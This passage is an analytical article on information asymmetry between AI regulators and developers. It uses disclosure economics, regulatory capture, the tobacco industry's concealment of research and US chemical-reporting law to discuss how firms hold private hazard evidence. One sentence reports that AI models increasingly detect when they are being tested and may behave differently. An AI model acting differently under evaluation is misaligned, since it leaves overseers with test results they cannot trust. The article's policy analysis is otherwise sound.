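# Information asymmetry between AI regulators and developers who hold private hazard evidence

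## Why officials depend on what firms know about danger

Information asymmetry between AI regulators and developers is the gap between what a company knows about the dangers of its models and what public officials can find out without its help. The company trains the model, runs the first tests on it and often uses it internally before any customer does. Officials mostly learn of a danger when the company volunteers the information, when a law requires the company to disclose it, or after harm has occurred. Regulators of medicines, chemicals, cars, aircraft and banks face the same problem. Economists have studied information asymmetry for half a century, mainly in markets where sellers know more than buyers about the product.

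Private hazard evidence is information about a product's dangers that officials cannot get unless the firm discloses it, such as a failed test, an engineer's memo, or a near miss known only inside the firm.

### What AI developers know

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several laws call such companies frontier developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes how these companies test a model before release. Benchmarks score the model on a fixed set of questions or tasks. Capability evaluations look for one dangerous skill, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. Red teams play the attacker and search for ways around the model's safeguards. Developers usually publish a summary of the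 tests in a "model card" or "system card". In 2025, 12 companies also published or updated safety frameworks, which set out what the company will do if tests show that a model has reached a given level of capability. Several developers added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons.

Officials see only part of the evidence about a model's dangers. According to Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025, developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal evaluations, and they keep much of this private. They also have internal systems more capable than any available to the public. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Before a model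 is released, nobody has an established way to check the developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable. California's SB 53 and a few other laws now require some reporting, which the firms write themselves.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers could tell governments, including plans for upcoming training runs, the results of internal and external safety evaluations, near misses, signs that a model can deceive people or help with weapons, and occasions when the company's own safety procedures failed or were not used. Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators without such information get caught off guard. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, for example, did not address foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

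Firms can know far more than regulators about their AI systems and still understand them poorly. Howell (2024) points out in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* that people inside AI companies are still learning what their systems can do. Test results can also mislead developers, since models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

### The principal-agent problem

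In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, that has different aims and knows more. Here the regulator is the principal and the developer is the agent. The regulator wants a model released only if it is safe enough for everyone it might affect. The developer earns money from release and bears only part of the harm, because the victims of a cyberattack or fraud are often people who never bought the product. Howell treats this problem as a constraint on all regulation and AI as an unusually hard case.

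Information asymmetry takes the form of adverse selection when the regulator cannot tell dangerous products or careless firms from safe ones. The classic analysis is George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad pay one price for all of them, which suits the owners of bad cars and drives away the owners of good ones. Similarly, two AI developers might submit safety frameworks in nearly identical words, though one has a large testing staff and a record of delaying releases and the other copied the text. Giving both a six-month review would waste the careful developer's time, but giving both a light check would let the careless one through. Some regulators respond with optional schemes that reward careful firms for identifying themselves.

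Moral hazard arises because the regulator cannot observe how hard the firm tries to keep its promises once the rules are in place, so the firm may do less than it promised. Suppose a developer promises to red-team every model before release. It could keep that promise with three people working for a week or thirty people working for three months, but the two teams will not find the same things. Bengio and colleagues report that the makeup of the red team, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools all strongly influence the outcome, and that finding no problems does not mean the risk is low. Competition increases the temptation to do less, since every extra week of testing gives a rival a week's head start.

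According to a 2024 result by Callander and Li, when firms know more than the regulator about what a technology will do, more competition among them makes it harder for the regulator to extract reliable information and makes beneficial innovations less likely to win approval. An earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) summarizes this result.

### Unraveling: why silence might give a firm away

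The argument that economists call "unraveling" suggests that the information gap should close without regulation, because buyers read silence as bad news and every firm except the worst therefore prefers to disclose. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains this with a seller of boxed apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows the number. If the label promises at least six, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the label is blank, they conclude that the box is empty.

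The same reasoning applies to AI safety. Take five developers whose models would be worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 to a buyer who knew how safe each one was. If all five say nothing, buyers pay the average, 50. The developers at 75 and 100 then publish their safety results to get a higher price. Buyers now know the remaining models are worth 0, 25 and 50, so they offer 25, and the developer at 50 publishes. The average of the last two is 12.5, so the developer at 25 publishes as well. Only the worst developer stays silent, and buyers offer it nothing. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) likewise concluded that buyers expect any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavorable.

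Grossman assumes that sellers cannot lie, that checking a claim costs nothing and that buyers know the seller has the information. The last assumption matters most for untested products. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the business. One answer is that outsiders cannot distinguish a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

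Return to the five developers and give each an even chance of never having run a safety test. An untested model is worth 50 on average. The silent group now mixes untested models with models that did badly, and the average value of a silent model works out at about 39:

(0.5 × 50 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 25) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 39

Silence is worth 39, so a developer whose test showed 25 gains 14 by hiding the result, and one whose test showed 0 gains 39. Buyers cannot tell either of them from a firm that has not run the test. If only one developer in ten lacked a test result, silence would be worth about 18, and only a developer whose test showed 0 would hide it. Officials therefore gain something from knowing that a test took place, even without its result, because the firm can then no longer claim to have no result.

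The other assumptions are also weaker for AI. Safety claims are expensive for outsiders to check, and sometimes impossible. A bigger problem is that unraveling works through the price customers pay, and a customer who buys a coding assistant has little reason to pay less because the model could also help a stranger attack a hospital. When the danger falls on third parties, firms may face no market penalty for silence, and only a regulator that treats silence as bad news can restore the pressure to disclose.

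Penalizing firms for concealment can make them disclose less. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Dye studied sellers who owe buyers damages if they are caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. Sellers disclosed less often as the damages or the chance of getting caught rose, probably because buyers pay more for an asset without a disclosed estimate when they expect compensation if it disappoints. A fine paid to the state would not have that effect, so the result applies only to penalties paid to buyers.

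### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

The law can require firms to disclose evidence of danger that they would not volunteer. But firms can only report what they know, and they can limit what they know by choosing to investigate less.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model this choice. A firm can pay a cost k to learn h, the harm its product will cause. Let π(h) be its profit when buyers believe the harm is h, E(h) the average harm across all products, and E(h|N) the harm buyers expect from a firm that discloses nothing. Under a duty to disclose, learning h is worth

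E[π(h)] − π(E(h)).

Without a duty, the firm publishes h only when it is below E(h|N), and learning is worth

∫ [π(h) − π(E(h|N))] f(h) dh, taken from 0 to E(h|N),

where f(h) is the probability density of h. The value without a duty is always larger, for two reasons. A firm that gets a bad result can bury it. And a firm that never tests comes under suspicion, because buyers lump it together with firms that are hiding something, so ignorance costs more. Firms therefore test more when they may keep quiet, and more good news reaches the public, while the bad news stays in the drawer.

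Polinsky and Shavell prove that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off, depending on the case, but they found no simple condition for telling which. They also show that firms tend to test too little even when they must disclose the results. When demand is linear, learning the truth is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society. In an earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), Shavell supported mandatory disclosure more firmly, concluding that sellers should have to disclose because freedom to stay silent encourages too much investigation. According to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, however, when owners already know something about an asset before they investigate it, mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome and voluntary disclosure is sometimes more efficient. AI developers usually have such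 prior knowledge, since they have observed the previous model and the partly trained version of the new one.

A worked example shows how strong the effect can be. A firm earns 100 from releasing a model. The model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model costs the firm 50 in liability. A test costs 1 and a repair costs 30.

| What the firm does | Calculation | Expected value |
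|---|---|---|
| Releases without testing | 100 − 20% × 50 | 90 |
| Tests, and repairs privately if necessary | 100 − 1 − 20% × 30 | 93 |
| Tests under a duty that blocks release of a dangerous model | 80% × 100 − 1 | 79 |

The figures assume that the firm cares only about expected money, that the test is never wrong, that a repair always works and that a repaired model still earns 100. The firm is liable whenever it releases a dangerous model, whether or not it knew of the danger. The duty covers only results that the firm has. Officials would discover a secret test, and their ban stays in force even if the firm could repair the model.

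Without the duty, this firm tests its model, because testing is worth 93 to it and skipping the test is worth 90, and no dangerous model reaches the public. The duty lowers the value of testing to 79, so the firm skips the test. The public then faces a 20% chance of a dangerous release, and officials have none of the evidence the duty was meant to collect.

Much of the damage comes from the ban. Suppose a firm that reports a bad result may repair the model and release it, at an extra cost D for delay and paperwork. Testing is then worth 93 − 0.2D, which is more than the 90 from releasing without testing if D is below 15. Higher liability is less effective than it looks, because it would have to exceed 105, more than the model earns, before the firm preferred testing under the ban. A firm that can lose at most its revenue of 100 would value release without testing at 80 and would still skip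 the test.

A minimum testing requirement, by contrast, removes the option worth 90 because no model may go on sale without the test. The firm can earn 79 or stay out of the market and earn nothing, so it tests, reports, and sells the model if it is safe. Society loses only the models that a repair would have made safe. If officials also allow release after repair, the value rises back to 93, the public is as safe as under private testing, and officials see the evidence.

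Polinsky and Shavell make the same point in general terms. They argue that the government should require disclosure if it could perfectly control how much firms test, but they doubt that it can. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test for resistance to a flame over 30 minutes but not for toxic smoke. The problem is worse for AI regulators because no test can cover every way a general-purpose model might fail. A testing requirement changes the firm's choice only for the dangers it lists, and for any others the firm still compares 90 with 79.

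Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, this makes voluntary and mandatory disclosure equivalent, because customers who expect full compensation do not care about the risk. The illustration includes liability but still shows a large effect, because a bad report there leads to a ban, whereas in their model it only informs customers. Their result is therefore little reason to treat voluntary and mandatory disclosure as equivalent when firms report to a regulator that can stop a release.

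### When developers and officials honestly disagree

The arguments so far depend on there being a fact about danger that the firm knows or could learn. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) start instead with developers who may sincerely believe that their products are safer than officials think, and whose beliefs no one can observe.

In the model, a developer can sell to everyone at once or first release the algorithm to a limited group (beta testing). Harm to the public grows with the number of users. The developer bears little or none of that harm and expects less of it than the rest of society does. The standard economic remedy is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the damage an activity does to others.

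Taxing harm after it happens works like full liability. The tax makes the developer behave exactly as society would wish, but only if the developer and regulator agree about the risks. Suppose a release would bring benefits of 40, the regulator expects harm of 60 and the developer expects harm of 10. The developer expects to pay only 10 in tax, so it goes ahead.

A tax on expected harm, charged in advance at the regulator's figure of 60, would stop that release, but developers would still do the wrong amount of beta testing. An optimistic developer thinks the trial will probably go well and lead to a profitable launch, so it values the trial more than the regulator does and exposes too many people to it. To correct this, the regulator must add a surcharge proportional to the difference between the gain the developer expects from a later launch and the gain the regulator expects. More optimistic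 developers would therefore owe more. If the regulator asks developers what they believe, they will feign pessimism to pay less. If it instead sets a single rate for the average developer, that rate will be wrong for most of them.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator control quantities, either by allowing full release or by capping the number of people in a trial. After the trial, the regulator approves the product for everyone or orders its withdrawal. The regulator need not know the developer's beliefs, because in the model every developer is at least as optimistic as society and so will want to sell right up to the cap. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax could achieve the same result if it confiscated all revenue from any developer that departed from the permitted numbers, but such a tax would in effect be a cap.

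The proposal depends heavily on the assumption that everybody sees the results of the trial. The paper is explicit that its developers disagree honestly and hide nothing, and that the trial creates information neither side had before. If the developer runs the trial and decides what to report, the developer again has private hazard evidence just when the regulator must approve or refuse. The model also measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so if officials have misjudged the risk, the cap enforces their mistake.

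Guerreiro and colleagues concede that the right policy instrument depends on the main problem. They argue that making firms pay for harm afterwards works well when developers know much more than officials and the two sides roughly agree about risk, and they see the American reliance on lawsuits as an example of this approach. Liability works less well, they note, when the damage exceeds what the firm can pay or when nobody can trace the harm to a particular model. Both conditions are plausible in the worst AI accidents.

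### Capture, with and without bad faith

Any scheme of testing and approval needs officials who judge the evidence independently, but the theory of regulatory capture holds that they often do not. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1971 that industries seek regulation because it can serve them by granting subsidies, keeping new competitors out or holding up prices. A few firms with a great deal at stake organize more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little, and politicians respond to whoever organizes. Guerreiro and colleagues consider this kind of capture, in which dominant firms shape policy in their own interest, a significant risk in AI.

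In capture through expertise, officials come to see a risk as the industry does because the industry supplies the knowledge, the data and the staff. This can happen without a deal between industry and politicians, and without anyone acting in bad faith. For example, an agency with no test for a new danger asks the companies how they test, and their categories become the headings on its form. The form therefore omits any danger that the companies do not measure. The people who can interpret the completed forms learned the subject at those same companies, and may hope to return.

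The conditions for capture through expertise are clearly present in AI. Howell describes a shortage of qualified people in the United States, with AI developers and regulators competing for the same ones. Kolt and colleagues proposed what developers should tell governments; the lead author did that work at Google DeepMind, and two co-authors were on its staff. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers of the assessment by Bengio and colleagues, although its writing team kept full control of the content. None of this is evidence of distortion. Capture through expertise is hard to prove because an official who has absorbed the industry's view will say the same thing as one who examined the question and found the industry right.

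A serious objection to limiting officials' contact with industry is that they will then write rules for a technology they do not understand. Howell argues that AI regulators need to know how the firms and sectors using AI operate, as well as how the technology works. Kolt and colleagues point to aviation regulators, who are allowed to carry out broad inspections of new aircraft technology, and to financial regulators, who have privileged access to new products. Kolt and colleagues ask for government bodies that are both technically competent and independent. They would also give outside experts much of the same safety information, so that officials can consult someone other than the companies.

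The objection succeeds against a policy of isolating regulators from companies, but it is a weaker defense of an agency that depends on companies for both the evidence and its interpretation. An inspector who trained at a manufacturer but can open the machine and test it is in a much stronger position than one who can only read the manufacturer's summary.

### Minimizing and exaggerating

Discussions of hidden danger usually assume that firms play it down. A firm has reason to do this when bad news would block or delay a release, scare off customers or strengthen a lawsuit, and when outsiders could mistake its silence for ignorance. It can play down a danger without lying, by choosing the easier test, stopping after the first clean result, or describing a failure as an anomaly. The temptation is strongest shortly before a launch, when a delay would hurt the firm most.

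Developers can gain from exaggerating danger when somebody else bears the burden of it, or when it advertises the product. The developers in the model by Guerreiro and colleagues feign pessimism to lower a tax. Stigler's account suggests that a developer could gain more from regulation that drives out its rivals. Suppose a licensing regime costs every developer 20 a year. A small developer with profits of 15 leaves the market. If its departure raises a large rival's profits by 25, the large developer ends up 5 better off, so it profits from anything that makes AI look dangerous enough to need licensing. A warning that a model is too powerful for general release can also impress investors and government customers, since the same AI skill is often both dangerous and valuable.

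The usual defenses work badly against exaggeration. Officials can treat a firm's silence as a sign of danger, but that does not expose a firm that openly overstates the danger. A rule against false statements covers few forecasts, because a prediction of what a model might do in the wrong hands is rarely false when it is made. A developer can also reasonably withhold its evidence on the grounds that publishing it would help attackers. Officials then cannot check the claim, and the firm may be right and may also profit if they believe it. The same firm can understate a fault in the model it is about to sell while exaggerating the danger of models that its competitors give away.

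## Tobacco: hazard research that came out through lawsuits

For about forty years, American cigarette companies concealed what their own scientists, executives and lawyers believed about cancer and nicotine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained firm authority over cigarettes only in 2009. Until the 1990s, a lawsuit was the main way to see the companies' files.

### What the companies knew and what they said

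In 1953 Claude Teague, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the published research on cancer and tobacco for the company and concluded that studies of patients tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. On January 4, 1954, the industry ran an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in newspapers across the country. The companies said they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and promised to pay for research overseen by independent scientists. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) quotes both documents. Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton represented Minnesota in its suit against the industry, so their commentary is partisan, but both documents came from the industry.

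Teague worked from published studies, so the evidence on cancer was already public. The companies hid that their own experts found it convincing. In the spring of 1958, three British scientists, at least one of them from British American Tobacco (BAT), visited American tobacco companies. They reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. Two years later, the companies went to trial over the cancer of a smoker named Lartigue, disputed any causal link, and won. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 1963, reasoning that a manufacturer does not insure its customers "against the unknowable".

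The companies understood nicotine well before the public did. Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote a memorandum on July 17, 1963, to prepare the company for the Surgeon General's first report on smoking. "Moreover, nicotine is addictive," he wrote, adding that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. The American television series Frontline published long extracts as *Addison Yeaman Memo* and reads them as an admission about lung cancer too. That reading is weaker, because Yeaman introduced the cancer passage as what he assumed the Surgeon General's committee would say. He did not qualify the sentence on addiction in this way.

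The Surgeon General did not declare nicotine addictive until 1988. Even in 1994, the heads of the tobacco companies each told a congressional committee that they believed nicotine was not addictive. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* compares their testimony with Yeaman's words.

Philip Morris also had experimental evidence. In 1980 it hired the psychologist Victor DeNoble to help find a nicotine substitute that would have the same effect on the brain without harming the heart. *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D* describes the main experiment. Rats with a tube in a vein could press two levers, one of which delivered nicotine. They pressed that lever repeatedly, and more often when the dose was smaller. Rats given a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the brain did not dose themselves. Rats given a drug that blocks nicotine only in the rest of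 the body continued to, which showed that they were pressing the lever for nicotine's effect on the brain.

The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted the paper and scheduled it for September 1983. In July, Philip Morris managers told DeNoble to withdraw it. The journal's editor later confirmed that the company had forced the withdrawal, according to Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of 83 study on nicotine*. On April 5, 1984, the company closed the laboratory and had the animals killed. DeNoble testified that the company justified this by saying the work conflicted with the industry's position in litigation.

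The experiment did not prove that nicotine is addictive, and DeNoble does not claim that it did. Rats work less hard for nicotine than for cocaine, and self-administration is only one sign that a drug can be abused. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that when the study became public that year, Philip Morris denied both that it had found nicotine addictive and that it had suppressed the results. The first denial is arguable, but the second is hard to reconcile with the withdrawn paper. DeNoble also recalls that the company encouraged him to publish only one study, which suggested that nicotine did not cause physical dependence because rats behaved normally after their nicotine stopped. Philip Morris was behaving like a firm in Polinsky and Shavell's model that is allowed to stay silent, and so discloses favorable results and withholds unfavorable ones.

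### How discovery works

In an American civil lawsuit, discovery is the stage before trial when each side can compel the other to produce evidence. It usually begins with written requests for documents on a given subject. The other side must search its files and either hand over what it finds or object. In the Minnesota case, the tobacco companies' lawyers claimed not to know what the requests meant by "addictive", "safer cigarettes" and "smoking and health". Lawyers can also take depositions, in which they question a witness under oath and keep a transcript.

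The judge settles disputes and can punish a party that refuses to comply. When American Tobacco defied an order to produce its health research, the Minnesota judge told jurors they could assume the missing information was unfavorable. The unraveling argument predicts that buyers will draw the same inference from silence.

Two protections limit what a party must hand over. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. The work-product rule covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit, although the other side can obtain the factual parts if it badly needs them and cannot get them elsewhere. A laboratory result does not become privileged just because a scientist sends a copy to a lawyer. A party that withholds documents must normally list them in a privilege log, with each one's author, date, recipients and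 subject, so that the other side can challenge the claim.

Under the crime-fraud exception, a client loses both protections by using a lawyer's services to further a crime or fraud. If the challenger gives the judge a factual reason to believe that the withheld papers may contain evidence of such a crime or fraud, the judge may then read them in private. If the evidence would support a finding of fraud unless the other side rebutted it, the client must hand over the documents closely related to the fraud. The exception covers continuing or planned wrongdoing, so a client can still get confidential advice about a past offense. A judge who applies the exception is not finding the client liable for fraud.

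Evidence that survives these disputes may still not reach a regulator. A judge can issue a protective order that requires the side receiving documents to keep them confidential, often to protect trade secrets. In a sealed settlement, the defendant pays the plaintiff and both sides agree to keep the terms, and sometimes the evidence, secret. Before the 1990s the tobacco companies refused to settle with smokers, so they had little need for sealed settlements. They relied on protective orders, which stopped one plaintiff's lawyers from passing documents to the next plaintiff's.

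### How lawyers shielded the research

The tobacco companies' lawyers understood early that plaintiffs could use the companies' files against them in court. In 1970 David Hardy, whose firm defended the industry for decades, warned Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer that employees' statements that smoking was dangerous could prove a smoker's case. Hardy wrote that the statements could also justify punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish willful or reckless conduct.

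The companies responded partly by putting lawyers in charge of research. The body that the industry had promised in the Frank Statement became the Council for Tobacco Research, whose scientific advisory board chose which studies to fund. According to *Sackman v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 1996), the council also ran "special projects", which the companies selected on their lawyers' advice without the board's involvement. The cigarette maker Liggett said these projects paid for research that might help in future lawsuits or congressional hearings.

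Preparing expert evidence for a lawsuit is legitimate, but some of the tobacco companies' lawyers also used privilege to keep work from a regulator as well as from smokers. In 1992 Judge Lee Sarokin, who was hearing a suit called *Haines*, quoted notes of a 1981 meeting of the companies' lawyers. One participant said they had put work under the lawyers' protection because they feared discovery by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising. "We did not want it out in the open," the participant said, in the excerpts reproduced by Frontline's *Plantiff v. Liggett Group*. Sarokin ruled that the crime-fraud exception to privilege applied, but an appeals court overturned the ruling on procedural grounds and removed him from the case.

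Philip Morris also moved sensitive work abroad, to a laboratory in Cologne that a senior officer described as a place to do things the company was reluctant to do in the United States. A handwritten note from the files of the company's research director, Thomas Osdene, contained instructions to ship all documents to Cologne and a promise to destroy important letters after acting on them. When lawyers asked about the note in a deposition, Osdene invoked his constitutional right against self-incrimination.

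By the time of the Minnesota suit, the companies were claiming privilege over more than 230,000 documents. According to Ciresi and colleagues, more than 19,000 of R.J. Reynolds's claims, about 40% of its total, concerned scientific research on smoking and health. The privilege logs often did not show what the documents contained. Reynolds described more than 6,800 documents only in phrases such as "scientific research" or "smoking and health issues".

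Commentators disagree about how far the tobacco lawyers broke the rules. Ciresi and colleagues cite specialists in legal ethics who thought the lawyers had perverted their role and possibly obstructed justice. Taylor argues in *Tobacco Lawyers and the Case For Cover-up Reform* that none of them committed a provable crime or even did anything most other lawyers would avoid. Taylor's view is more worrying for regulators because it implies that a firm can hide a great deal of hazard evidence through ordinary legal practice.

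### How the documents became public

The first large disclosure came in the 1980s, when a New Jersey court ordered the companies to release thousands of pages to the lawyers suing them in *Cipollone*. Those lawyers asked to withdraw from tobacco litigation in 1993, after ten years, because of the cost. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds had boasted in 1988 that the industry won such cases by making its opponents spend all their money.

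Yeaman's memorandum became public through a theft. Merrell Williams, a paralegal who reviewed documents for a law firm representing Brown & Williamson, took about 4,000 pages of the company's papers. He had seen them only because the company's lawyers were preparing for lawsuits. The papers reached Congress in 1994. A sender using the name "Mr. Butts" also delivered a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, and the papers ended up on the internet. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (Glantz et al., 1995) found in them a sophisticated legal and public relations strategy to avoid liability for the diseases that tobacco causes.

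Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross sued the tobacco companies in August 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers. The companies offered the documents they had already produced in other cases, and many observers thought there was little left to find. The state refused and demanded all of the companies' documents.

| Company | Pages produced in earlier lawsuits | Pages produced in Minnesota |
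|---|---|---|
| Brown & Williamson | 1,350 | more than 4 million |
| Philip Morris | about 140,000 | more than 6 million |
| BAT | none | several million |
| All defendants | several million | about 35 million |

So much paper could have hidden the evidence. When the judge still expected only nine million pages, he calculated that five lawyers, each reading one page a minute for twelve hours a day, five days a week, would need nine years to read them. The companies' lawyers had already built indexes of the documents, on which R.J. Reynolds alone had spent $90 million. Minnesota fought for sixteen months, as far as the US Supreme Court, to obtain the basic entries, such as titles, authors and dates. The indexes helped its lawyers decide which documents to pursue, including those the companies were withholding as privileged.

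The court eventually applied the crime-fraud exception on the advice of a special master, a lawyer the judge had appointed to examine the privilege claims. On April 7, 1998, the companies handed over more than 39,000 documents that they had claimed were privileged. They settled on May 8, just before the case went to the jury, and agreed to pay Minnesota about $6.1 billion over 25 years. The settlement also kept open two depositories, in Minneapolis and Guildford, England, to hold the millions of pages. A congressional committee subpoenaed most of the formerly privileged documents and put them online.

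Later in 1998, the four largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 52 state and territorial attorneys general. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) puts the payments over the agreement's first 25 years at $200 billion to $240 billion.

Because the Minnesota case settled, no jury weighed the evidence. A federal judge, Gladys Kessler, weighed it in a suit that the US government filed in 1999 under the racketeering law, which Congress wrote mainly to fight organized crime. On August 17, 2006, she ruled that the companies had conspired to defraud the public. *A Judge Accepts a Claim Paralleling the Mafia and the Tobacco Industry* (Sebok, 2006) gives the length of her opinion as 1,683 pages. An appeals court upheld the ruling in part, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010. The judgment is better evidence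 of concealment than the Minnesota lawyers' account, because Kessler heard both sides at a full trial. She ordered the companies to publish corrections, but these did not appear in newspapers and on television until 2017 and 2018, according to *10 appalling tobacco facts*.

The University of California, San Francisco, runs a public online archive of the tobacco industry's papers. According to a 1978 Brown & Williamson memo in the archive, listed in SourceWatch's *Future Consumer Reaction to Nicotine*, very few consumers knew that nicotine was addictive. In the 1980s the companies were telling juries that the hazards of smoking were common knowledge.

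### What lawsuits can and cannot do for regulators

Discovery gave outsiders private letters and minutes, which companies seldom volunteer to regulators. These papers show what staff believed, which studies they stopped and why, all of which a firm may choose to leave out of a safety report. Lawyers can then question those staff under oath. Once the papers are public, regulators and researchers can use them for other purposes, as federal officials later did with documents from lawsuits against the chemical company DuPont.

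However, the public first saw Yeaman's memorandum 31 years after he wrote it, and the rat study 11 years after Philip Morris withdrew it. A leak exposed the memorandum, and congressional and FDA inquiries exposed the study, so even these delays make legal discovery look faster than it was.

A lawsuit requires a plaintiff who has already been harmed and can pay to sue. Smokers lost their early cases partly because they could not prove what the companies knew, and they could get that proof only through costly litigation. The state of Minnesota and a large insurer eventually got it because they could afford four years of disputes over documents. When a product's harms are hard to trace to one maker, there may be no such plaintiff.

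Secrecy agreements can keep evidence from regulators even when a witness wants to talk. DeNoble had signed a lifelong confidentiality agreement with Philip Morris. In 1986, after he presented some of the nicotine research at a conference, the company's lawyers wrote to him that he had broken the agreement. When FDA investigators contacted him in February 1994, he first told them that he was bound to secrecy. He met the FDA's commissioner that April and testified to Congress the same month.

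The most serious objection to relying on discovery is that firms may respond by writing less down or studying less. Philip Morris did both. It closed DeNoble's laboratory because of litigation, and its head of research wrote that the company had taken great pains to eliminate written contact with the Cologne laboratory. *Tobacco industry lawyers as "disease vectors"* (Guardino and Daynard) reports that tobacco companies often failed to do safety research or to share the results. A regulator that depends on lawsuits may therefore find, years later, that the evidence it needs never existed.

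Defenders of litigation can reply that fear of exposure also deters concealment. A firm that expects a jury to read its files has reason to fix a danger or warn about it. Yeaman himself suggested a voluntary warning on cigarette packs, partly because it would help the company argue in court that smokers had accepted the risk. Manufacturers also can't safely plead ignorance, since courts expect them to keep up with the science on their products. According to one Philip Morris document, the industry should do more medical research because failing to do so could lead to negligence claims.

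How well this deterrent works depends heavily on how long exposure takes. Suppose a firm earns 10 a year by hiding a study until it is exposed. Exposure is certain and costs the firm 200, and the firm discounts future money at 7% a year.

| Years until exposure | Present value of the gains | Present value of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41 | 143 |
| 30 | 124 | 26 |

A company that conceals a hazard loses if it is exposed after 5 years and gains a great deal if it is exposed after 30, with a break-even point at about 13 years. Concealment is more attractive if the company might never be caught, or if its managers expect to retire before it is. The tobacco companies eventually paid enormous sums, but the executives who made the decisions in the 1950s and 1960s had little reason to expect that.

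In the California report requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, Bommasani and colleagues treat tobacco as a warning against leaving disclosure to the courts. They write that litigation did bring out the necessary information, but only after a public health crisis lasting decades. They want policymakers and outside experts to see AI developers' internal evidence about risk, and they favor independent checks and protection for whistleblowers. They argue that disclosure alone is not enough, because the tobacco companies confused the public even about published research. They say they are not attributing the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers.

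Bommasani and colleagues expect openness to benefit careful developers, because publishing their safety practices and having them independently verified would reduce their exposure to lawsuits. The tobacco history supports this only in part. Hardy feared documents that proved a company knew of a danger, and a published test failure proves that a developer knew. Public warnings helped the tobacco companies in court, because the companies could argue that smokers had chosen the risk. AI developers, several of whom already face lawsuits, might use that argument against their customers. It would be little help if the lawsuit came from a hospital that had never used the model but was attacked by someone who had.

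## Chemicals: the duty to report substantial risk

Since 1977, US law has required chemical companies to disclose the kind of evidence that tobacco companies kept in their files. Under Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that finds signs that a chemical is dangerous must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), even if it has not yet hurt anyone. The provision responded to concern that manufacturers were slow to disclose what they knew. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* gives the example of vinyl chloride, an ingredient of plastics that caused a rare liver cancer in factory workers.

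### What companies must report

The duty applies to anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical, with no exemption for small businesses. It begins when the company obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. EPA guidance defines a substantial risk as one of considerable concern because of how serious and how likely the effect is. A company need not report information that it knows the EPA already has.

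The duty to report begins with evidence of risk, which usually appears well before proof. EPA told companies in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) to give less weight to the extent of exposure when an effect is more serious. A company should immediately consider cancer or birth defects found in an animal study, even if the chemical is still in the laboratory and the company believes nobody is exposed to it. The company should not carry out an exhaustive risk assessment first, or weigh the danger against the chemical's economic benefits.

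Suppose 11 of 50 rats fed a company's chemical develop tumors, compared with 2 of 50 untreated rats in the same study. The company's toxicologists suspect that the effect occurs only in rats, and an earlier study found nothing. Under the EPA's guidance, the company should report the tumors now and can make those arguments in its notice. If the law required a report only after the chemical had harmed someone, the EPA might not learn of the risk until workers developed cancer decades later.

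The company has 30 calendar days to report, up from 15 working days before 2003, and must telephone immediately about an emergency spill. A company that fails to report on time can face criminal penalties as well as a civil fine for each day of delay. The maximum fine was $25,000 a day until January 1997 and $27,500 in the years after that (EPA, 2004). According to EPA's *Reporting Requirements*, a company with a formal internal reporting procedure must tell employees who report a danger whether it forwarded the finding to the EPA and, if it did not, that the law protects their right to go to the EPA themselves.

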